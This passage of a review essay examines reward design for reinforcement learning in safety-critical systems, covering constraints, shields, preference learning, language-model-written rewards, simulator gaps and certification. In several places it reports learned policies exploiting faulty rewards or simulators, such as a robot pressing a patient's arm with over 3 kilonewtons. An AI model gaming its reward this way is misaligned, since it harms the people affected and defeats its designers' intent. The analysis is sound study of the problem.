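If the aisle carries a risk of one in 1,000, the best policy within the limit takes it on a tenth of trips, which brings the overall risk to the one in 10,000 that the owner allows. A policy that always picks the same route can't mix routes this way, and training may swing between the aisle and the detour as λ rises and falls.

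Limits are also easier to revise than weights. *Human-Centric Active Perception* gives both for the same four scenarios. Tightening one cost's limit from 180 to 40 leaves the other two limits unchanged. In the weighted version, the same change cuts the reward's weight from 0.67 to 0.33 and raises another cost's weight from 0.33 to 0.41, even though that cost's limit stays the same. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found such weights hard to guess. In a task where an agent had to reach a goal and stay out of lava, most policies trained with hand-set penalties either broke the lava rule or navigated badly.

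*Position* (2025), which argues for using constraints throughout deep learning, adds that a constraint can produce compromises that no weighted sum can. In El Mabsout and colleagues' model of two competing objectives, every choice of positive weights left one objective at 0. If the engineer instead requires the second objective to reach at least 0.25, the best plan is to split effort equally. A multiplier method may still struggle to find that plan, because for any given λ it also maximises a weighted sum.

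A reward can approximate a limit by penalising only the amount above it, but *CSPO* (2026) explains why this often needs a very large coefficient. If the penalty is ρ × (excess)² and, as in the aisle example, each unit of extra collision probability is worth 4,100, the learner's best policy exceeds the limit by 4,100/(2ρ), which is never zero. To keep the collision probability no more than 10% above the limit, ρ has to be about 205 million. Coefficients this large make training noisier and can make the policy too cautious.

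The engineer still has to define the cost function, choose the limit and supply a simulator in which the accidents can happen. If the simulated workers always step aside, the measured collision rate is zero, λ falls to zero, and the robot learns nothing about avoiding people. The limit also applies only to the average, so an insulin controller limited to one dangerous blood-sugar low per patient per year could meet the limit even if one patient in ten had ten lows and the rest had none.

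### Blocking unsafe actions

A multiplier rises only after the learner has exceeded the limit. Tanmay Ambadkar, the AutoSpec paper's lead author, says in an AIhub interview, *Extending the reward structure in reinforcement learning* (2026), that most constrained methods commit many violations in training before they learn to be safe. That rules them out for learning on a real machine.

A shield is a program that prevents the violations by checking each action against a model of the environment and blocking the unsafe ones, both during and after training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with a delivery drone that must avoid hitting a building as it flies over a grid of cells in gusty wind.

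The program starts by marking the cells where the drone would crash. It then marks every cell from which the wind could push the drone into a marked cell, whatever the drone does, and repeats this until it finds no more cells to mark. The shield allows only actions that can't lead to a marked cell. If the model is right and the drone starts in an unmarked cell, it never crashes.

This worst-case treatment may leave no safe action, because a freak gust or erratic aircraft is always possible. A probabilistic shield allows some risk. For each action, it calculates the chance of a crash within the next h steps if the drone flies as safely as possible afterwards, and blocks the action if that chance is above a threshold ε.

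Könighofer and colleagues tried this with h = 20 and wind that displaced the drone 5% of the time. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route between the buildings. With ε at zero, the shield forced it to fly all the way around. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them, and it learned faster and collected more reward than in the other two cases.

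The threshold doesn't cap the risk of the whole flight, though. In another of their examples, the agent chooses four times between a safe action, A, and action B, which fails 10% of the time. The total risk over the four steps must stay at or below 10%. The shield allows B at the first step because the agent could choose A from then on, and it allows B at each later step for the same reason. An agent that takes B every time fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. A shield could keep track of risks already taken, but Könighofer and colleagues note that this is harder to compute and tends to be overcautious.

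A shield enforces safety separately from the reward, so the reward can be simpler. Loon's balloons had a similar safety layer, but it used fixed thresholds instead of calculating what could happen next. Someone still has to write a reward for the task, because a drone could satisfy the shield by never taking off.

The engineer also has to list the unsafe states, choose ε and h, decide what the drone should do if it enters a marked cell anyway, and above all get the model right. A shield can't protect against a building that the model omits or the camera misclassifies. Current methods are also limited to models with billions of states, far fewer than the 10⁴² arrangements in Delgrange and colleagues' smallest grid world. Leaving out details that don't affect safety, such as the drone's destination, can make the model much smaller.

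Ambadkar's method, RAMPS, learns the model from data. It fits simple linear equations to the system's movements, estimates an error margin that covers 99% of its one-step predictions, and blocks actions that could lead to a violation several steps later. Ambadkar reports 90% fewer violations and ten times the reward on simulated robots with up to 348 state variables, where earlier methods of this kind handled fewer than ten variables. But some violations remain, and the engineer has to define "unsafe" in terms of measured quantities, which isn't possible when the only input is a camera image.

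### Rewards compiled from logic

Delgrange and colleagues used a logical formula to choose between finished policies, but a formula can also produce the reward for training a policy. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a diagram with one point for each stage of the task, such as "nothing collected", "blue flag collected", "failed" and "done". The learner's state then includes the current stage, so the reward can depend on what has already happened, which solves the problem of the two shelves.

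The simplest compiled reward gives a fixed amount D for reaching "done" and 0 otherwise. Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that maximising it also maximises the chance of completing the task. Every run earns either D or 0, so without discounting the average return is D times the probability of success. Because this reward is sparse, they make learning easier by adding potential-based shaping, which uses the distance to the next stage and from there to the goal.

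Other ways of rewarding progress can ruin the result. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) gives an example in which a robot has 25 steps to collect an orange flag and a blue flag without touching a yellow one. The paper compares three policies under two rewards, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The first reward gives 1 for each stage completed. The second gives 0.9 for each stage, with a small penalty for every step without progress.

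| What the robot does | Is the task complete? | Return with stage rewards | Return with a penalty for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects the blue flag at step 10, then runs out of time | No | 0.39 | −1.15 |
| Collects the orange flag at step 16 and the blue flag at step 20 | Yes | 0.34 | −1.33 |
| Goes straight to the yellow flag and fails at step 5 | No | 0 | −0.69 |

With the stage rewards, the robot that stops halfway scores higher, because discounting shrinks the two late rewards to less than one early one. With the penalty for delay, the robot does best by failing as quickly as possible. To fix this, Kwon and colleagues check during training how often the robot completes the task. If it succeeds too rarely, the program increases the reward for the stages that the robot hasn't been reaching. In the example, an increase of 100 raises the last flag's distance value from 1 to 101, so finishing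 becomes worth far more than stopping halfway.

The formula was correct throughout, and the faults came from converting it into numbers. But even a perfect conversion would not add what the formula leaves out. An engineer who writes "deliver the package and never touch a worker" has not ruled out knocking over shelves. All runs that satisfy the formula also count the same, however roughly the robot handles the package.

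### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method, treats the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wanted. It assumes that the reward led to good behaviour in the training environment, and uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each candidate for the true reward θ:

P(θ | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | θ) × P(θ).

The first factor on the right is large if the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment also scores well under θ.

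Suppose no oil was ever spilled in the simulated warehouse. Two candidate rewards are identical except that one has no penalty for driving through oil and the other subtracts 100 points. Both give the training behaviour the same score, so the written reward doesn't favour either, and if they started equally likely, they remain so. The robot then finds oil on a shortcut in the real warehouse that would gain it 5 points. A robot that takes the written reward literally drives through, while one that averages the two candidates expects to lose 45 points and goes around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robots were more cautious and planned for the worst of the plausible rewards.

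This is a sensible response to a missing term, but it works only if the candidates can refer to oil. A real building is also full of things that the simulator didn't include, and a robot that assumes the worst about all of them may not deliver much. Mechergui and Sreedharan's objection also applies, since there may be no single reward that fits both the engineer's picture of the world and the real one.

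### Learning from comparisons

People can often say which of two runs is better even if they can't say why in numbers. Preference learning fits a reward to such choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. If G₁ and G₂ are the returns of two runs under the reward that the program is learning, the model gives the probability that a person prefers run 1 as

1 / (1 + e^(−(G₁ − G₂))).

If two runs have equal returns, the predicted chance that a person chooses either one is 50%. The predicted chance of choosing the run with the higher return is 73% if it leads by 1 and 95% if it leads by 3. The program adjusts the reward to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Typically it then trains a policy on that reward, shows people some of the policy's runs, and updates the reward with their choices.

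The formula shows why comparisons are a poor way to set the penalty for a disaster. If everybody prefers a late delivery to a collision, a gap of 10 between the two returns already gives this choice a probability of 99.995%, so a gap of 50,000 fits the answers hardly any better. Such answers are therefore not enough to choose between a penalty of 10 and one of 50,000, although the two lead to very different driving. To set the penalty, people would have to choose between mixed outcomes, such as a thousand quick deliveries with one collision and a thousand slow ones with none.

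A learned reward can also fail when it is reused to train a new policy. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) distinguishes the policy trained while the reward is still changing from a new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward. The original policy may behave well even when the new one doesn't, so a team that plans to retrain for new hardware can't treat a well-behaved first robot as proof that the reward is good.

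For a safety-critical system, the larger obstacle is that people need to see bad runs as well as good ones, and someone has to produce them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* describes a method called ReQueST, which instead simulates the runs using a learned model of how the environment responds. The user then assigns rewards to the simulated behaviour.

### Learning a reward without running the system

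*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) goes further with EARS, a method that needs no model of how the environment responds. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and write a few measurable features as short programs. For lockdowns, these features might be the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of the rules. The models also estimate the highest and lowest total each feature could reach over a whole run.

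EARS then generates hypothetical runs by drawing a random total for each feature within its range. It picks pairs of runs that differ in at most two features and whose ranking under the reward is still uncertain, and asks for a preference. A question might compare a long, strict lockdown and few critical cases with looser rules and more cases. EARS then calculates a weight for each feature from the answers.

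Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on Pan and colleagues' lockdown, insulin and traffic simulators, with two "true" rewards for each. A language model read a description of the aims and then answered EARS's questions. They compared this with direct prompting, in which a language model read the same description and wrote the reward itself. They used two kinds of description, one that a careful person might write and a more detailed one based on the true reward's code. The table shows each reward's Trajectory Alignment Coefficient with the true reward over 500 test runs. The coefficient ranges from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings).

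| Task and true reward | Direct prompting, realistic description | EARS, realistic description | Direct prompting, detailed description | EARS, detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown, with a political cost | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Lockdown, without it | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, mainly health | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, mainly cost | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
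| Traffic, speed and safe distances | 0.27 | −0.03 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The minus signs are the most likely reading of the published figures. This uncertainty matters most for the −0.43, because the only exception to EARS's advantage given in the paper's discussion is the traffic reward with safe distances, and a score of +0.43 would fit that better.

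EARS did best on insulin, where it turned a nearly useless reward into a good one. It failed on traffic with safe distances, where neither method got above 0.27, and probably on lockdowns with a political cost. In the lockdown task, the true reward includes a penalty of 10 for tightening the rules by one stage when nobody is infected, as much as for a day on which the entire population is critically ill. Two such steps carry a larger penalty than 192 days of the strictest lockdown, which add up to 19.2. The realistic description only says to be "very hesitant" to tighten early, and no reader could guess the size of the penalty from that. The detailed description does state the relative weights, but direct prompting still scored −0.14.

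EARS scored 0.73 on the same lockdown task when the true reward, rather than a language model, supplied the preferences. Its features were therefore good enough, and most of the problem came from the description or the language model's use of it. The 0.73 may be slightly too high, because the researchers fitted the simulated judge to the same 500 runs they used for scoring.

Nobody trained a policy on any of these rewards. The 500 test runs came from policies being trained on the true reward, so a policy trained on the EARS reward might behave in ways that none of them show. Pan and colleagues' proxies also correlated well with the true reward on the runs used to measure them. No people answered the questions either, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge imagined runs that may be physically impossible.

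### Language models that write and revise rewards

Engineers usually do have a simulator, and in that case a language model can take over the trial and error too. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, repeats four steps:

1. Propose: a language model reads the task description and the simulator's code, and writes a batch of reward functions.
2. Train: reinforcement learning trains a policy on each one.
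3. Evaluate: the program scores each policy on the task and records how every term of its reward changed during training.
4. Revise: the program keeps the best reward, and the language model uses it and the records to write the next batch.

Eureka's feedback consists only of numbers, so it can't distinguish a humanoid that throws a package to the target from one that pushes it there. Lee and colleagues built the Reward Design Agent (RDA) to correct this. RDA splits the instruction into subtasks, and a model that can process images scores each subtask from videos of the trained policy.

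In one run, the humanoid moved the package by leaning on it with its chest. RDA's video model detected the weak hand contact, and RDA rewrote the reward to multiply forward motion by the contact of whichever hand was touching the package less, so pushing with either hand off the package earned no reward. The package had been reaching its target since early in the search, but the instruction-following score rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the later rounds.

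| Source of the reward | Tabletop tasks: success | Tabletop tasks: follows the instruction | Humanoid tasks: success | Humanoid tasks: follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

These are real gains over human-written rewards, but the comparison favours RDA. Each person supplied one reward, while RDA picked the best of several in each of five rounds. When Lee and colleagues limited RDA to one candidate per round instead of eight, its success rate on two test tasks fell from 1.0 to 0.2. Lee and colleagues also wrote the instructions for the humanoid tasks, so the benchmark's designers wrote their rewards without seeing the wording they would be judged against. And a language model, GPT-4.1, scored how well each policy followed its instruction, which may favour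 a method that uses a similar model to choose its rewards.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied errors in a language model's first draft of a reward function. Most often, either the intermediate rewards added up to outweigh the reward for reaching the goal, or the model misinterpreted the simulator's variables. In a grid world where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time with a sparse reward and 97.6% of the time with the model's reward after rounds of diagnosis and revision.

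Their controls suggest that the diagnosis accounts for only part of the gain. Putting a standard list of common faults in the prompt recovered much of it. When the language model had that list and a full description of the simulator for its first draft, revising the draft gave no significant advantage in any of six comparisons. Writing four separate rewards and keeping the best was also competitive. On LavaGap, where the agent has to cross a room without stepping into lava, agents did worse with the language model's rewards. They succeeded 64% of the time with no added reward, 38% with the first draft and 54% after revision, although results varied widely between runs.

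### What the benchmark scores leave out

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) introduced BIRD, a benchmark for comparing such methods on equal terms. It tested six of them on up to 21 simulated robot tasks, using the same language model to write all the rewards. Five of the six trained 40 policies per search. REvolve, which maintains several families of rewards instead of a single best one, performed best on three of the four groups of tasks, and RDA performed best on the fourth. The other methods were hard to tell apart.

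The researchers also switched on 30 design choices one at a time, and only four clearly helped:

- judging each policy at the point in training where it scored highest on its own reward
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model
- ranking rewards by whether the task succeeded
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its work

Later rounds brought less and less improvement, probably because the language model mostly adjusted the weights of terms it had already written, as engineers do by hand.

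Four of the six methods, including Eureka, choose between candidates using a score that somebody else wrote. On three of BIRD's task groups, this score is the benchmark's own hand-written reward. The language model then finds a reward that is easier to learn from, but a person still has to supply the reward that defines success.

If that definition is faulty, a better search exploits the fault more thoroughly. One of these searches produced the robot that pressed on a patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons while scratching an itch. It did well on the hand-written reward and badly on a separate reward meant to reflect patients' preferences. Nine of 67 clips of learned humanoid policies for walking and crawling earned more than 75% of the score that counts as success, and the raters found all nine unnatural. To check that the score was at fault, the researchers wrote two simple programs by hand,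 one that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock on the spot. Both earned about as much.

Only two people rated the clips, both of them co-authors of the paper. They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the study's purpose. Their ratings agreed well on whether a task was complete (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54). Their count of 11 in 75 clips is therefore weak evidence of how often high-scoring policies misbehave. The finding about the scratching robot doesn't depend on their ratings, because the simulator measured the force.

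A language model's judgement is also weakest on video. The model's ratings of low-scoring policies were about as close to the benchmark's scores as the human ratings were, but on high-scoring policies its average error rose to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for the human raters. So a method like RDA gets its least reliable feedback when it has to choose between a good policy and a very good one. The researchers recommend giving the model measurements that a camera can't show, such as speed and contact force. An engineer could limit force without any judge, because an international standard for robots that work alongside people already lists limits that could be used directly as constraints.

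## What else keeps reinforcement learning out of safety-critical systems?

Suppose one of these remedies succeeded completely and gave an engineer a reward that matched the user's wishes in every situation. The controller could still fail because its simulator was wrong or its sensors missed something, and a regulator could still refuse it for lack of proof that it was safe. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, listed nine obstacles to using the method on real systems:

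- learning from fixed records of an earlier controller
- learning on the real system from few trials
- large numbers of measurements and possible actions
- safety limits that the controller should never, or only rarely, break
- incomplete measurements, and systems that change over time
- rewards that are unspecified, combine several objectives or have to reflect risk
- operators who want explanations
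- too little time to compute each decision
- delays in sensors, actuators or rewards

The list isn't a ranking, so the reward's place as one of nine items is little guide to its importance. The tokamak researchers likewise named the reward as one of three drawbacks. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), a longer follow-up, gives the reward more prominence. It reports that system owners often have no clear picture of what they want to optimise, and that much of the work of deployment goes into deciding how to trade off objectives.

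### The right reward in slightly worse conditions

One experiment in the 2020 paper comes close to isolating the other obstacles. The researchers trained learners on four simulated machines, then made the conditions worse in several ways at once. In the easy version, actions and measurements arrived three steps late and the reward ten steps late. Sensors had a 1% chance of sticking or dropping out for a step, and there was a little noise. With only one of these disturbances, the learners still scored close to their best. The table shows average scores, out of about 1,000, for one algorithm, D4PG.

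| Task | No disturbance | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Walking on two legs | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Walking on four legs | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Walking as a humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

The reward formula stayed the same throughout, so the losses came from the conditions. This is good evidence that a correct reward isn't enough. But Dulac-Arnold and colleagues used standard learners not designed for such disturbances, and later algorithms may cope better, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much each obstacle matters today.

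### When the simulator is wrong

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the simulator used for training and the real system. In a recent case, a learned controller ran the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) compare this controller with the factory's rule-based one over 90 simulated days and three real days.

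| Measure | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from the target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

The learned controller outperformed the baseline in simulation but did worse than it on the real plant, even though the team had calibrated the simulator with measurements from the factory. Over two days, the simulator's totals were within 6% of the real figures for electricity and 5% for gas.

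As with Loon's balloons, the controller's score on its own reward helps locate the fault. That score was bad too, so the reward reflected the failure correctly and the fault was elsewhere, most likely in the simulator. A heavier penalty for cool water might still have helped by making the controller keep a wider margin, though at a higher running cost. The comparison is rough because each controller had only three days of real operation and the two started from different storage temperatures.

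### When the sensors miss something

Partial observation means that a controller's measurements don't cover everything that matters. Hot and cold water form layers in the factory's storage tanks, so three temperature sensors per tank are too few to show how much heat a tank holds. The controller also received no forecasts of demand or electricity prices.

A reward function cannot make up for a missing measurement. Suppose a warehouse robot passes a blind corner with a worker behind it on 1% of trips, and stopping to check lowers its return by one point. Every trip looks the same to the robot, so it can either stop every time and lose a point per trip, or never stop and hit somebody on 1% of trips. The reward determines which it chooses. With a camera that covers the area around the corner, the robot can stop only when someone is there, which loses an average of 0.01 points per trip and injures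 nobody.

### No practice on the real system

According to Könighofer and colleagues, the unsafe actions that a learner takes while exploring impede the use of reinforcement learning in safety-critical systems. A good simulator would avoid this problem, but the 2019 list came with a warning that real systems rarely have one. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of systems that interact with people, names two central challenges: too little exploration data, and changes in the environment that force engineers to redesign and redeploy the algorithm.

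Commercial deployments suggest that the freedom to experiment is important. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews confirmed cases such as taxi dispatch, hotel pricing and video compression. It finds that companies confine the learner to one narrow component, and that deployment is more common where decisions repeat often and feedback comes quickly.

Alibaba's system for restocking warehouses covers more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. Its reward treats a one-point cut in the share of days out of stock as worth about two days' less stock on hand. This is an exchange rate like those in the driving and lockdown rewards, but it didn't prevent deployment. A company can test such a rate on some of its products and adjust it, and a mistake only costs money. Developers can't set the penalty for a collision by the same trial and error, because a mistake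 could injure someone.

The case nearest to a safety-critical one is BCOOLER, which controlled the cooling plants of two commercial buildings in live tests of about three months each. It learned from records of the plants' past operation, so it needed no simulator. Its reward was minus the energy used. Comfort and safety were separate limits, and the controller chose only from actions it predicted would stay within them, with a margin for uncertainty in its predictions. When it found no such action, it handed control back to the existing system. It cut energy use by 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

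BCOOLER and the Darmstadt controller both ran thermal plants, but only BCOOLER beat the controller it replaced. BCOOLER had a simpler reward and also learned from real data, so the comparison can't show which difference was decisive.

### Showing that a network is safe

Engineers usually check a safety-critical controller part by part, but a trained neural network has no parts with separate jobs, and methods that prove properties of whole networks don't scale well to large ones. Testing is the usual substitute. *Testing reinforcement learning systems* (Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed) reviewed 49 studies published up to May 2025 and found that the testing frameworks lacked validation in real applications. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) argues that the learning process must be demonstrably safe as well as effective, and offers a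 framework for arguing that it is.

A group led from Michigan Technological University, with US Army funding, has proposed two procedures. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, divide the work into seven steps:

1. Write the requirements.
2. Choose the algorithm and build the simulator.
3. Write the reward, the cost functions and the safety requirements.
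4. Train.
5. Evaluate the trained controller.
6. Compare candidates and qualify one.
7. Integrate it into the system and use it.

The reward is therefore part of one step, while steps 5 and 6 produce evidence about the finished controller. In *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) applied the process to a landing drone and found that, without suitable training, failure rates rose by up to 60% under realistic disturbances.

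The companion procedure looks for hazards by adapting System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson that treats accidents as failures of control, not just as chains of broken parts. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates it on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The analysts first list the losses to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as flying within 0.25 m of an obstacle. They train one policy for the whole mission but test it separately in navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing. In each phase they look for actions that are missing, mistimed, too weak or wrong for the situation, and add disturbances to find out when these occur. Then they restrict where the drone may fly, or change its training or reward, and repeat the process.

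In the obstacle test, the drone succeeded on every flight in still air, on 95% of flights in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, on 55% at 9 and on 40% at 18. It also flew too close to the trees. To improve its performance in wind, the researchers added 3 million training steps at each wind level, and their 2025 slides report that success rose from 55% to 95%. To keep the drone farther from the trees, they added a penalty to the reward, but they have published no result for that change. The paper reports that the drone came too close even in calm air with a single tree, while the slides report that it kept its distance there.

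RL-STPA therefore requires the reward to cover the hazards it finds, but it relies more on a faithful simulator, experts who can divide the mission into phases, and extensive testing. The paper lists eight kinds of disturbance, including sensor delay, fog and wind. Testing every combination at five levels each would take 5⁸, or about 390,000, test conditions. The researchers propose sampling the more important ones and acknowledge that this can miss rare failures.

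Their conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second is hard to accept, since one flight in 20 failed at that speed. Even 20 successes in 20 flights would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 flights without a failure. A better reward might lower the failure rate, but it wouldn't reduce the number of flights needed to show that the rate is below one in 10,000.

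Hazard analysis is also slow. For *From Silos to Systems* (2024), three analysts met every two weeks from February to August 2023 to work through two STPA analyses, including one of a learned insulin controller. That controller was still at the research stage, and the analysts did not consider how a clinic would operate it.

### Certification

Certification is an outside body's written assurance that a product meets specified requirements. Existing aviation rules largely predate machine learning and give no settled way to show that a controller trained by trial and error meets its requirements. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, identifies the underlying difference: ordinary software implements written requirements, while a learned function comes from data. An inspector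 can trace a line of conventional code to the requirement it serves, but no single weight in a neural network corresponds to a requirement.

A perfect reward would not solve the certification problem, because a certifier needs evidence of what the controller does, not only of what it was trained to do. But reward design and certification both start from measurable requirements. If nobody can state in measurable terms how close a drone may fly to a person, the engineer can't write the reward and the certifier has no requirement to check the controller against.

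### What people who deploy it report

In *Deploying Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Haj Yahmed, Abbassi and colleagues (2023) sorted 357 questions about deployment from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The largest specific category was computing infrastructure, with 21% of the questions. Another 14% were about setting up the learner's environment, and no category concerned the reward. They then surveyed 21 researchers and practitioners, 81% of whom had encountered problems with the environment. Asked what was missing, individual respondents named the gap between training and production, changing conditions, and the difficulty of explaining reinforcement learning to other teams.

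This evidence against the bottleneck claim is weaker than it looks. The researchers excluded questions about development, when engineers write rewards, and many of the questions concerned game engines and web browsers.

Lademann and colleagues also warn that a controller that behaves very differently from the familiar one may put operators off, even if it performs well. In the hotel case, managers would not act on room allocations they couldn't explain, so the learner set only an average discount, which the managers could read from a table. Projects can also end for reasons outside engineering, as Loon's did when the company closed. None of these surveys includes evidence from the operators of hospitals, aircraft or power stations on why a project stalled, which would settle the matter.

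### Which failures a better reward would fix

Individual cases are more informative than the surveys, because some of them show what happened when engineers changed the reward or left it alone.

| Case | What went wrong | Would a better reward have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Published driving rewards | Most ranked a crash above staying parked | Yes |
| Drone near trees | It flew closer than 0.25 m | Probably |
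| Drone in wind | It failed on 45% of flights at 9 metres per second | No, practice in wind fixed most of it |
| Factory heating, cool water | The real plant behaved differently from the simulator | Only by adding a safety margin |
| Factory heating, electricity prices | The controller didn't exploit cheap and expensive hours | Partly |
| Plasma shape on TCV | A stricter reward improved accuracy only in simulation | No |
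| Loon's balloons | A planner beat the learned controller on its own reward | No |

These cases aren't a random sample, so the number of rows on each side means little, but they do suggest a pattern. The reward was most clearly at fault in the driving papers, where the objectives compete and nobody had agreed on their relative importance. Where the target was a position or a temperature, something other than the reward usually failed first.

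The row on electricity prices is mixed because several obstacles acted together. Lademann and colleagues blame the missing forecasts, the reward's weights and the discount factor. The controller chose an action every three minutes, or 480 times a day. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, a saving made a day later would count for 0.8% of its value. Including correct prices in the reward therefore helps little if the controller has no price forecasts and the next day's savings are discounted to almost nothing.

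An inaccurate simulator can also make a sound reward exploitable. The Darmstadt controller kept switching its storage tank between charging and discharging. Suppose each switch wastes 10 cents' worth of heat but saves 5 cents elsewhere, and the simulator counts only 2 cents of the waste. Each switch then gains 3 cents in simulation, so the controller learns to switch as often as it can, and the real plant loses 5 cents each time. The reward values heat correctly, but the simulator underestimates how much is lost. A small average error in the simulator offers little protection, because training favors the actions whose rewards the error inflates most.

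Safeguards can also affect the reward. The factory returns control to the old rules when the water gets too hot or too cold. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that a learner unaware of such limits may come to rely on the backup. The Darmstadt team's reward included a penalty for ending a training run early, which gives the learner a reason to stay within the limits itself.

Testing adds to the work of fixing every mistake in the reward. When a hazard analysis leads an engineer to change the reward, the engineer has to retrain the controller, and the old tests provide little evidence about the new network. If the safety case rested on 30,000 flights, the engineer has to repeat them.
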